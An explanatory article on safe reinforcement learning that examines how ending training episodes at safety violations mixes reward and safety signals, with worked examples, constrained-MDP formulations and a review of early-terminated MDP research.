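# Ending Training Episodes on Safety Violations: How It Mixes Reward and Safety Signals in Reinforcement Learning

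## Rewards, costs and the ways an episode can end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. After each action, the agent's environment, usually a simulator, returns a new state and a number, the reward. Training consists of many episodes, each running from a reset to an end. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain events, such as collisions, while it pursues reward. One common way to impose this requirement is to end the episode as soon as the agent breaks a safety rule.

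Suppose a simulated robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal across a room, and a hazard lies on the shortest path. Researchers have made different choices about what happens when the robot touches the hazard. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024), a paper on robot navigation, a collision ends the episode at once, whereas earlier methods penalized the robot for the contact and let it carry on towards the goal. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) let the robot drive through some hazards and record a cost, a separate number that leaves the reward unchanged. One of the training methods they compare subtracts that cost from the reward. Designers can also add a safety layer that corrects a dangerous action before the robot carries it out, as described in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018).

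### Return and value

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it gives, for each state, a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward under its current policy. Values obey a one-step recursion, which holds on average over the actions and next states that may follow:

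V(s) = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Many algorithms learn values from this equation by moving their estimate of V(s) a little towards the target r + γV(s′) after each step. This is called bootstrapping, because the target itself contains an estimate. Values, and any errors in them, therefore spread from later states to earlier ones. The number used for V(s′) at the end of an episode will affect the estimates for the states that lead there.

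### Termination and truncation

The value an algorithm assigns to the state after an episode's last step depends on why the episode stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates termination from truncation. An episode terminates because of the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure at the task. No further reward is available, so the value after the end is zero. Truncation is an outside cutoff, typically a time limit. The agent could have kept earning reward, so the algorithm still uses its estimate of the next state's value, V(s′).

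Whether an episode terminates or is truncated changes what the agent learns to do. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent has no reason to avoid crossing it in a state that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. With truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, and gives up some speed to do so.

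An algorithm that treats a timeout as a termination can learn the wrong value for a state. Suppose that the robot earns a reward of 1 for a step across open floor and that the algorithm estimates the value of the next state at 50. With γ = 0.99, the target is 50.5. If the episode times out on that step and the algorithm sets the next state's value to zero, the target is 1. If this happens on half the visits, the estimate drifts towards 25.75, which is wrong in both cases because the timeout changes nothing about the floor.

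Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the remedy. For a task that has no natural time limit, the target should be

- r, when the environment itself ends the episode;
- r + γV(s′), in every other case, timeouts included.

Pardo and colleagues tested the rule of bootstrapping at timeouts in a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as terminations always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that kept bootstrapping at the timeout learned to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. In a larger problem, a simulated one-legged hopper trained under the rule on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports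 significant gains from the same correction, especially on the simulated runners Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit. If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend instead including the remaining time in what the agent observes.

A safety violation can count as a termination under Gymnasium's definition, because it depends on the state. Pardo and colleagues, however, extend their rule for time limits to any early stop that the environment does not itself cause, and a robot that brushes a hazard can often keep driving. The designer therefore decides whether the hazard is terminal. If it is, the algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero, and all of the stop's safety signal comes from that zero. If the designer stops the episode but lets the algorithm bootstrap, the stop itself does not lower the learning target, and the agent has little reason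 to avoid it. The bootstrapped estimate would also be poor, since the agent never sees what follows.

Resetting the simulator and setting future reward to zero can be done separately. *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots whose title is short for "Constraints as Terminations", uses termination only to stop counting future reward, so the simulation need not restart. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that a value of zero after termination is too low an estimate when rewards are always positive and too high when they are always negative. In the second case, the agent benefits from ending the episode early.

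### Costs, budgets and constraints

The main alternative keeps safety out of the reward altogether. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has a cost function alongside its reward function, and a budget d that the designer sets. If R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the cost budget is 8. The first policy is better in ordinary reinforcement learning because its return is higher, but only the second is admissible in the CMDP because the first exceeds the budget.

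Most algorithms for CMDPs descend from the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a price. The agent maximizes

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price: λ rises while the measured cost exceeds d and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it. The method is convenient because, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note, values add up. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the mixed signal r − λc is the value of the reward minus λ times the value of the cost, so an ordinary algorithm can train on the mixture. An action that brings 3 more units of reward and 0.8 more units of cost than the average action is still worth taking at λ = 2, where it nets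 1.4. At λ = 4 it nets −0.2 and the agent learns to drop it.

A fixed penalty looks similar, but the designer has to guess its size in advance. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give this as one reason to keep reward and cost separate. A comparison by Tomilin and colleagues suggests how much the guess can matter. They trained variants of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Plain PPO, which ignores costs, stayed within the budget in 12 per cent of cases, and PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward did so in 50 per cent. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier stayed within it in 96 per cent of cases but seldom reached high rewards. The multiplier also gives no protection while it is still adjusting. On a task in which a humanoid had to keep under a speed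 limit, the Lagrangian agents exceeded the budget during training and met it only by the end.

A budget of this kind is a soft constraint. It allows some cost and usually applies to an average, so a policy with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets a budget of 25. Hard constraints allow no violation. Wachi and colleagues describe several formulations stricter than an average budget, including one that caps the total cost of every episode with probability one and another that caps the cost of every step.

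Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. A hard constraint is thus the limiting case of a soft one, with d = 0, and its definition does not require the episode to stop. In practice, hard constraints and termination often go together. In its hard setting, *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark built on a first-person shooter game, ends the episode at the first step with a positive cost, although some of its tasks undo the agent's progress instead. Benchmarks with soft budgets can also use termination. In CRAX, a hazard adds cost and the episode continues, but a two-legged walker that falls over ends the episode and loses any reward it could still have earned.

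### The confound

The objection to ending an episode on a safety violation is that it mixes the reward and safety signals. The agent forfeits all the reward it could still have earned, so it learns safety through the reward signal. The size of this penalty depends on how much reward remained, regardless of how severe the violation was. A low return may then reflect weak task skill, unsafe behaviour or both.

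Ending episodes on safety violations confounds safety with task performance, because a low return can come from either an early violation or slow progress. A robot that earns 1 per step and hits the hazard at step 200, ending the episode, has an undiscounted return of 200. A robot that never touches the hazard but earns only 0.2 per step over 1,000 steps has the same return, although the first robot needs to learn to avoid the hazard and the second needs to learn to drive better.

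No single work seems to make this whole argument, but several make parts of it. The closest is *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which tests whether a reward term that repels a robot arm from obstacles makes the arm safer. The experimenters first tried ending the episode at each collision, but the policy without the repelling term collapsed to a collision rate of 100 per cent during training. According to the paper, a comparison with that policy "would reflect a failure to learn" and would show nothing about the effect of the missing safety term. So the experimenters let the arm pass through obstacles, at a penalty of 0.2 per step.

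These were preliminary runs on one task, and the reward formula suggests a more specific reason for the collapse than general difficulty. At every step, the reward subtracts the arm's distance from the goal and a constant penalty. Until the arm has learned to collect the positive terms, it can lose reward on most steps, so ending the episode with a collision can lose less than continuing. The paper does not offer this explanation, but it would account for a policy that collides every time. Termination can also hinder learning where no such incentive exists. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, agents without the safety layer often failed to converge, which the paper attributes to frequent terminations in tasks with sparse reward. In one such task, a spaceship that earned reward only at its target went back to a distant starting point after each violation.

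The measurement problem also arises in imitation and reward learning, which train an agent from human demonstrations or preferences instead of a hand-written reward function. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) write in *DERAIL* that wrongly assigning zero to terminal states "confounds evaluation" of these methods. They built two tiny tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or leave and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay in the first and leave in the second. Two implementations of GAIL, a popular imitation algorithm, matched expert performance in the first task and did worse than random in the second. A third GAIL implementation showed the opposite pattern. If only one of the tasks had been used, a built-in preference for long or short episodes would have looked like skill.

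By default, imitation, a software library for these methods, blocks several algorithms from training on episodes of variable length. Its documentation explains that a termination condition carries information about the reward. In CartPole, for example, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, so an algorithm only has to learn that the reward is positive. The warning concerns agents that have to infer the reward, so it does not apply directly to a robot whose reward is known. In both cases, however, the rule for ending an episode can affect results that are then attributed to the learning method.

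*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), which studies agents that an outside party such as a human may stop, takes a more favourable view. It describes avoiding termination and maximizing reward as "in fact, aligned", though they may look like competing goals, because an agent that survives longer can collect more. This is true whenever staying in the episode increases the return, and it is why termination can teach safety. The confound remains, though, because two aims that push the return in the same direction are hard to separate by looking at the return. A designer can easily fix part of this problem by also counting violations. But the count doesn't show what the robot that stopped at step 200 would have earned by step 1,000, and the robot still trains on the mixed signal.

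## What termination does to the learning signal: a worked example

Suppose the robot is about to touch the hazard. If the episode continues after the contact, the algorithm's learning target for that step is r + γV(s′). If the contact ends the episode, the target is only r. The difference is the implicit penalty for the violation:

γV(s′)

Ending the episode removes the discounted value of all the reward the robot could still have earned. A light brush against a traffic cone therefore lowers its return by as much as a collision with a person, if the same amount of reward lay ahead in both cases.

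Let γ = 0.99 and let the task have no time limit. A skilled robot that earns a reward of 1 per step has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so it loses 99 in discounted future reward if a violation ends the episode. A weak robot that earns 0.1 per step has a value of 10 and loses 9.9. If the designer doubles all rewards, both losses double, even though the hazard is no more dangerous.

### Skill that looks like safety

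Suppose there is also an unsafe shortcut through the hazard, which gives 20 more reward than an ordinary step and ends the episode. The weak robot takes it because it gains 20 and loses only 9.9 in future reward. The skilled robot would lose 99, so it drives around the hazard.

The break-even point is a reward of about 0.2 per step. If training gradually raises a robot's reward from 0.1 to 1 per step, the robot stops taking the shortcut when the reward passes about 0.2. A plot of its violations would make the robot look safer, even though only its skill at the task has changed. If the designer then moves it to a harder course where it gets 0.1 per step again, the shortcut becomes worth taking again.

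The claim in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* that avoiding termination and maximizing reward are aligned therefore holds at a given state only if γV(s′) is larger than the reward for the violation. Doubling every reward does not change which is larger, because the shortcut then earns 40 and the two robots' losses from termination become 19.8 and 198. But if the designer instead changes only one part of the original reward, adding a speed bonus that raises the shortcut's reward to 120, both robots take the shortcut.

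The implicit penalty also depends on how safe the robot already is. If a robot earns r per step and has a probability p of ending the episode by accident at each step, its value is

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For the skilled robot, with r = 1, an accident rate of 1 per cent per step cuts the implicit penalty from 99 to 49.7. At 10 per cent the penalty is 9.1, low enough that the shortcut is worth taking. The robot's survival mass, the share of the discounted future that it reaches before failure, is then about 9 per cent, so termination takes away little future reward. The deterrent is therefore weakest when violations are most frequent, which is usually early in training.

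### When ending the episode pays

If the reward is −0.1 on every step, the value of continuing forever is −10 and γV(s′) is −9.9. Ending the episode replaces that −9.9 with 0, so the robot gains 9.9 by driving into the hazard. Designers often give a small negative reward per step to encourage speed, so they can easily create this case by accident. Once a robot reliably reaches a rewarding goal, continuing may be worth more than stopping.

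Even a skilled agent can have an incentive to enter an unsafe state. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023) gives an example with four states in which every move has a reward of −1. The unsafe end state is one move from the start, and the goal is two moves away. If actions always work as intended and entering the unsafe state carries no larger penalty than any other move, the best policy goes straight there, for a return of −1 instead of −2. The safe route becomes optimal only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

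A designer can reverse the incentive by adding a constant to every reward. *CaT* assumes that rewards are never negative, and any reward with a lower bound can be shifted to meet that assumption. Adding 0.2 per step changes the reward from -0.1 to 0.1, so ending the episode now loses 9.9. In walking tasks this constant is called an alive bonus, because the robot collects it while it stays upright. An alive bonus of 1 would raise the weak robot's penalty from 9.9 to 108.9 and the skilled robot's from 99 to 198, so neither would take a shortcut worth 20.

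The bonus works, but it is a safety signal that the designer has placed inside the task reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed it from the task rewards of three simulated walking robots so that these rewards would not "implicitly encode the safety objective". In their tasks, a fall counts as a safety violation and ends the episode. Removing the bonus removes only part of the implicit penalty, because a robot that falls still loses the reward it would have earned by moving forward.

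### Violations near the time limit

With a time limit, the penalty can also depend on when the violation happens. Take an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps in which the skilled robot earns 1 per step. A violation at step 10 loses the last 990 steps of reward, but one at step 990 loses only 10. Once fewer than 20 steps remain, the shortcut worth 20 gains more reward than termination loses. If the robot can observe the time, it can learn to drive safely for about 980 steps and then cut through the hazard.

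Whether it learns this depends on how the algorithm treats the time limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a typical configuration. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the algorithm discounts at 0.99 during training and keeps bootstrapping at the time limit, but not at a true termination. Evaluation adds up rewards without discounting. If hazards ended the episode in this configuration, the penalty would not depend on what the skilled robot hit. In training, it would be 99 at both step 10 and step 990. In evaluation, the robot's return would fall by 990 if the episode ended at step 10 and by 10 if it ended at step 990.

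### A cost that stops at one

Keeping a separate cost does not solve the problem if the first violation still ends the episode. Suppose the robot would spend 30 steps in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step, and the budget is 25. The full episode would cost 30 and exceed the budget, but ending it at the first violation records a cost of only 1, so the constraint appears to be easily satisfied.

The Lagrangian method then reacts in the wrong direction. A simple version of its update after each episode is

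λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the episode's cost, d is the budget and η is a step size. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a scaled rule of this form with an upper limit on λ. Let η = 0.01. An episode with a cost of 30 raises λ by 0.05, so the agent becomes more cautious. An episode with a cost of 1 lowers λ by 0.24, and five such episodes bring it from 1.2 to zero. From then on the agent trains on reward alone, and the implicit penalty is all that deters it. The weak robot can take the shortcut in every episode at an average cost of 1, and λ will never rise. No policy can breach the budget, because no episode can cost more than 1.

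The designer can restore the constraint by setting a budget below 1. Thomas and colleagues point out that if an unsafe state ends the episode, each episode contains either 0 or 1 unsafe states, so the expected number is the probability of a violation. A budget of 0.05 therefore allows violations in 5 per cent of episodes. This constraint can bind, but a momentary contact counts the same as 30 steps in the hazard.

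A results table for *OmniSafe*, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), shows how termination can cap the measured cost. The table includes methods that stop an episode when its accumulated cost passes a limit. Some of these methods have an average cost of exactly 25.00, which a footnote attributes to the stopping rule. This average doesn't measure how much cost the policies would have accumulated if the episodes had continued. On one task in the same results, plain PPO without termination had an average cost of about 374.

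A method's average cost can be acceptable even when some episodes contain long runs of violations. On a task in which a robot pushes a box, Tetteh and Fleming found that one method had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 204. If each episode had stopped at its first violation, the evaluation could not have distinguished these long runs from single contacts.

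Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified a navigation task so that any collision with a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1, then trained two constrained algorithms and one ordinary one on it. In the main comparison, the budget was zero, but all three algorithms still learned short runs with high returns and frequent collisions. The cap cannot explain this result, because the multiplier can never fall when the budget is zero. The paper attributes the result to the difficulty of maximizing reward while minimizing cost. An appendix repeats the comparison with a budget of 25, which is too high to bind when the first collision ends the episode.

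Expected cost can miss failures in other settings too. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained a Lagrangian agent to balance a pole while choosing how long to wait between actions. The final agent's episodes often ended early, but the expected-cost signal did not reveal this.

### What the agent never sees

Termination also removes data. If the robot touches the hazard at step 200 of a possible 1,000, the algorithm receives no data from the remaining 800 steps. The simulator can start a new episode immediately, so the total amount of experience need not shrink, but more of it comes from the early part of episodes. With an accident rate of 1 per cent per step, only about one episode in 150 reaches step 500. If the hardest part of the course lies beyond that point, the robot gets very little practice there.

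Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, call this problem limited state visitation. They mapped where a randomly acting agent went in a small two-dimensional world bounded by lava. The agent visited a much smaller area when the lava ended the episode than when the agent could pass through it. They consider this the main difficulty for existing algorithms in such environments, because a policy trained on a small set of states must generalize to the rest.

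The robot also never learns to recover from a violation, because the data contain no sequence of actions that starts inside a hazard and leads out of it. *CaT* objects to ending the future reward at every violation because an agent that enters a region where it breaks a constraint learns nothing about how to get out.

Sun and colleagues reply that an ideal policy never breaks the constraints, so an agent does not need to learn how to proceed after a violation, and time spent in forbidden states is wasted. This argument is convincing when a violation is final, as when a drone crashes and cannot fly again. Termination also preserves the steps before the violation, which contain much of what the agent needs to avoid it. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a car approaches a pedestrian so fast that braking can no longer prevent a collision. The agent can learn to slow down earlier even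 if episodes end at the impact.

But trained policies are seldom ideal. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* reports that a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation at every reward-penalty setting tested. If such a policy controls a real robot that can keep moving after a collision, the robot has to act in states its training never covered. When violations are recoverable, this missing data can make a policy less safe.

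### Separate records and larger penalties

The obvious way to address the confound is to report violations separately from return. The fast but unsafe robot and the slow but safe one from the previous section show how much this helps.

| | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.2 |
| Steps before the episode ends | 200 | 1,000 |
| Return without discounting | 200 | 200 |
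| Return with γ = 0.99 | 86.6 | 20.0 |
| Episodes ending in a violation | 100% | 0% |

The robots have equal undiscounted returns but differ in the last row, and the reward per step shows which one is better at the task. Several researchers already keep such records. Thomas and colleagues plot return against the total number of violations, and *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* counts the episodes that end in a violation separately from the reward.

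Without termination, every walking robot collects the full alive bonus, 1,000 points in one standard task, whether or not it falls. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the bonus during training so that returns with and without termination would be comparable.

However, separate records do not change the training signal. The algorithm still maximizes the discounted return, which is more than four times as high for the fast robot as for the slow one. For a robot that earns 1 per step, all the rewards after step 200 add only 13.4 to the discounted return from the starting point, so a violation that ends the episode then reduces that return only slightly.

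A terminal penalty does change the training signal. If the designer subtracts P when a violation ends the episode, the robot's total loss is

P + γV(s′)

With P = 50, the weak robot loses 59.9 and the skilled robot 149, so neither takes the shortcut worth 20. But their losses still differ by 89.1, because the part that depends on reward has not changed. Only the weak robot would take a shortcut worth 100. Because the penalty is fixed, the scale of the rewards also matters. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and leaves P at 50, the original shortcut is worth 200 and the weak robot's loss is 149, so the weak robot takes the shortcut again.

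A large enough penalty can outweigh any shortcut, and the next section covers a proof of this. How large it must be, however, depends on the task reward. Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for environments without randomness. They treat an unsafe state as one that the agent can never leave and in which it pays C at every step. If a violation always follows within H steps of the action that makes it unavoidable, it is enough that

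C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. If the rewards range from 0 to 2, the figure doubles to about 21. If they range from −1 to 0, it is about 111, because the penalty has to outweigh the relief of ending a long run of charges.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) also shows that the threshold depends on the reward function, the discount rate and the longest time that can pass before failure. In the undiscounted tasks that Nangue Tasse and colleagues study, the threshold grows with the range of rewards and the expected length of the longest episodes. It is also higher when the agent has less control over whether it ends up safe. Their algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values so far, so the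 penalty adapts when the rewards change. On the navigation task with fatal collisions, it had far fewer failures than the other three algorithms, but lower returns.

Setting the penalty very high to be sure it is large enough can slow learning. In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, agents trained with larger penalties committed fewer violations but learned the task more slowly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small grid with lava, where large penalties lengthened training and small ones left the agent unsafe.

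Unlike termination alone, a terminal penalty can reflect how serious a violation is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest weighting penalties by severity, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. But the implicit penalty can distort the weights. If the designer sets P at 10 for the vase and 50 for the baby, the skilled robot loses 109 for breaking the vase, while the weak robot loses only 59.9 for hitting the baby.

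## Early-terminated decision processes: the case for ending the episode

The implicit penalty makes it hard to scale an agent's losses to the harm it does, but a designer who wants no violations at all can accept this, because the loss only has to outweigh any reward a violation could bring. Sun and colleagues build a general argument for termination on this point. They prove that ending an episode once its cost exceeds the budget, with a low enough final reward, turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one with the same best policy. A standard algorithm can then solve it, with no multiplier to adjust. They were inspired by the observation that people who meet danger tend to stop at once and rarely learn how to behave safely in the middle of it.

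### The construction

A constrained problem with a cost budget d and episodes of H steps can be converted into an early-terminated version, the ET-MDP. The ET-MDP adds an end state that the agent can never leave, and it includes the total cost so far, b, in the description of each state. While b ≤ d, the environment behaves as before and gives the normal reward. Once b > d, the agent goes to the end state and receives a terminal reward r_e, which the designer chooses.

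Standard algorithms need the running total b because they assume the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Without b, the same contact with a hazard could end one episode but not another, depending on how much of the budget the robot had already used. If the budget is zero, the first cost ends the episode, so the designer can leave b out.

The proof considers only policies that ignore b when choosing an action. An agent that reacts to b may beat the best policy of the original problem, for example by cutting through hazards until the budget is nearly gone and driving around them afterwards. Sun and colleagues nevertheless say that the agent should observe the remaining budget and the remaining time in tasks with a positive budget. This departure from the proof is harmless because the agent still has to stay within the budget.

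### The proof

A policy that stays within the budget never reaches the end state. Its episodes are the same in both problems, so its return is the same too. A policy that exceeds the budget at step h collects its rewards up to that step, plus r_e. The designer therefore needs an r_e that puts even the best of these totals below the best safe return, V*:

r_e < V* − max(r₁ + … + r_h)

The maximum is over all policies that exceed the budget. If the inequality holds, the best policy in the ET-MDP is safe. Safe policies have the same return in both problems, so this policy is also the best one in the constrained problem.

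Suppose the budget is zero, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the skilled robot receives a reward of 1 per step on the safe route. The shortcut through the hazard again gives 20 more than an ordinary step. The violation with the highest return is to drive safely for 999 steps and take the shortcut on the last one, which returns 1,020 rather than 1,000. Any r_e below −20 therefore makes every violation return less than staying on the safe route.

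The proof applies r_e once, but the formal definition of the ET-MDP applies it on every remaining step. A low enough r_e works in both cases, but the same value can produce very different penalties. With r_e = −1, the total penalty for a violation at step 10 of 1,000 would be 1 under the proof and about 990 under the definition. Like the proof, the published algorithm applies r_e once, adding it to the reward for the violating step and then ending the episode.

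The proof also assumes that at least one policy stays within the budget. If none does, the ET-MDP still has a best policy, but that policy just earns the most reward before exceeding the budget.

### Loose and tight constraints

The inequality also shows that termination can work without a penalty (r_e = 0) if every unsafe policy earns less before its violation than the best safe policy earns in a whole episode. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the constraints are loose or tight, a distinction that Sun and colleagues draw.

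A constraint is loose if the policy with the highest return already satisfies it. The usual example is a simulated walker that earns reward for moving forward and must not fall. A fallen walker makes little progress, so the best policy already avoids falling. A constraint is tight if it changes the best policy, as when lava lies on the direct route to a goal.

If rewards are never negative and the constraint is loose enough that a safe policy can match the best unconstrained return, that policy stays optimal under termination even without a penalty. An unsafe policy earns no more before its violation than it would have earned over the full episode, and that full return is no higher than the best safe policy's. If the two tie, any termination reward r_e below zero favors the safe policy. The argument fails when rewards can be negative, because ending the episode early can then increase the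 return.

With a tight constraint, how low r_e must be depends on where the tempting reward is. If the goal is on the far side of a strip of lava, termination stops the agent before it gets there, so entering the lava earns nothing. But if the agent collects the reward on contact with the hazard, as with the shortcut worth 20, it keeps that reward when the episode ends, so r_e has to be low enough to cancel it.

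### Random outcomes and average budgets

Sun and colleagues first define the budget as a limit on expected cost, as is usual, but in their proof they limit the cost of each episode. The two limits agree when the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because every episode from the same start is then identical.

The constrained problem and the ET-MDP can have different optimal policies if random policies are allowed. Suppose the budget is 1 and a robot can take either a slow route with a return of 10 and no cost, or a fast route with a return of 20 and a cost of 2. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose the route, its average return is 15 and its average cost is 1, which the constrained problem allows. In the ET-MDP, every episode on the fast route exceeds the budget and ends early. If r_e is low enough, the best policy is to always take the slow route, which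 has a return of 10.

Random environments cause a similar problem. Let the budget be 25, and suppose that the fast route has no cost in 90 per cent of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest. Its average cost is 10, so it is admissible and the constrained problem prefers it. In the ET-MDP, a tenth of the episodes on that route end early. If the robot has earned 10 by then, the expected return is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 + r_e) = 19 + 0.1r_e

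An r_e below −90 favors the slow route, so an r_e that is low enough for the proof selects the wrong policy here. A higher r_e selects the right policy only because it happens to suit these numbers. In a random environment, r_e acts as a fixed penalty on the probability of exceeding the budget, and the designer has to guess its value, as with any other fixed penalty.

As r_e falls, the agent's priority becomes minimizing the probability of a violation, and return only decides between equally safe policies. Fan, Zhang and colleagues adopt this order of priorities explicitly in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*. This aim is sensible when a violation would be a catastrophe, but it differs from staying within a budget on average.

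In some environments no policy can rule out a violation. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to one. If an agent crossing a wet floor has a 0.1 per cent chance of sliding into the hazard at every step, every action is unsafe by this definition, and about 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes will contain a violation, whatever the value of r_e.

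### How much data termination can save

Sun and colleagues also argue that termination makes learning more efficient. Their calculation applies to deterministic problems with a finite number of states, in which an agent that enters the forbidden states cannot leave them. They measure regret, the total reward an algorithm loses while learning, compared with the best policy. The lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is proportional to the number of states.

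Termination replaces all the forbidden states with a single end state. If |S| is the total number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones, then the worst-case regret without termination, divided by the worst-case regret with it, is at least

|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

If lava covers 128 of the 256 cells in a 16-by-16 grid, the ratio is 256/129, or about 2. It is about 4.5 with 200 lava cells and 1.04 with ten. With one lava cell it is exactly 1, so the bound implies no saving. Shorter episodes may bring further savings, which the formula does not include.

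The bound is weaker than it looks, because the two worst cases come from different problems. The worst case without termination comes from a problem whose constraint never binds, so no episode would end early and termination would save nothing. The calculation also assumes that every violation is final, so it does not cover recoverable violations, for which the missing data matter most.

*The Courage to Stop* (2025) makes a related case for ending unproductive episodes. It argues that uninformative experience "pollutes" the stored data that many algorithms learn from and can make optimization harder. Its method uses the agent's value estimates and statistics from the learning updates to decide when to stop. It is meant to end episodes that have little left to teach, whereas stopping at a safety violation can interrupt a very informative one.

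### The maze experiments

In the main test of a tight constraint, an agent starts in the centre of a maze with sides of length 16 and has 32 steps to reach a goal on the right edge without touching lava. It gains a reward of 30 for each step at the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. Sun and colleagues compared their agent with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, and with two constrained methods: PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and CPO, which restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget.

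| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Termination with Context TD3 | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The successful agent combined termination with Context TD3, a version of TD3 with a short memory. CPO and PPO had no such memory and don't reuse old experience as TD3 does, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of termination.

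The terminal reward, r_e, probably mattered too. An agent that has not yet found the goal loses 0.1 per step, so stepping into the lava on its first move would save it 3.1 over the rest of the episode. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10 in the maze, which turns this gain into a loss of 6.9. The penalty is trivial for an agent that can reach the goal, because 20 steps there earn 600. Setting r_e to zero would not change the best policy, but an agent in early training might then never find it.

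Termination limits each maze episode to one contact with lava, but training lasted 100,000 steps, which is at least 3,125 episodes, and any of them could have ended in the lava. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their method solves a known defect of Lagrangian methods, the violations that occur during training.

### Memory as a remedy for limited visitation

The memory in Context TD3 is meant to counter limited state visitation, the narrow range of states an agent experiences when episodes end early. The idea comes from meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. Sun and colleagues treat each starting state as a separate task. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, summarizes the agent's last few states, actions and rewards. The policy receives this summary as an extra input, and a second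 network produces a similar summary for the value estimate.

The paper tested Context TD3's memory in mazes where the agent started either in the centre every time or at a random position. Context TD3 did much better than plain TD3 with the fixed start, which limits how much of the maze the agent sees. The agent's coordinates already contain everything it needs to choose its next move, so the paper attributes the gain to better generalization from limited data, not to remembering the past. But Context TD3 also beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 ordinary control tasks from another benchmark, so some of its advantage is unrelated to termination.

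### Treating a budget as zero

Sun and colleagues also tested three tasks that allow some cost. Two come from the navigation benchmark Safety Gym, one with a point-shaped robot and a budget of 25, and the other with a car and a budget of 50. In the third, PointGather, the agent collects apples and avoids bombs, with a budget of 0.1, or an average of one bomb every ten episodes. Because bombs are counted in whole numbers, applying this budget to each episode separately would allow none.

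In these experiments, the agent had a cost budget of zero, so the episode ended at the first cost. The paper calls this simplification a tightened approximation. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar approximation, which replaces a cumulative budget with a limit on each step, as easier to solve but more conservative.

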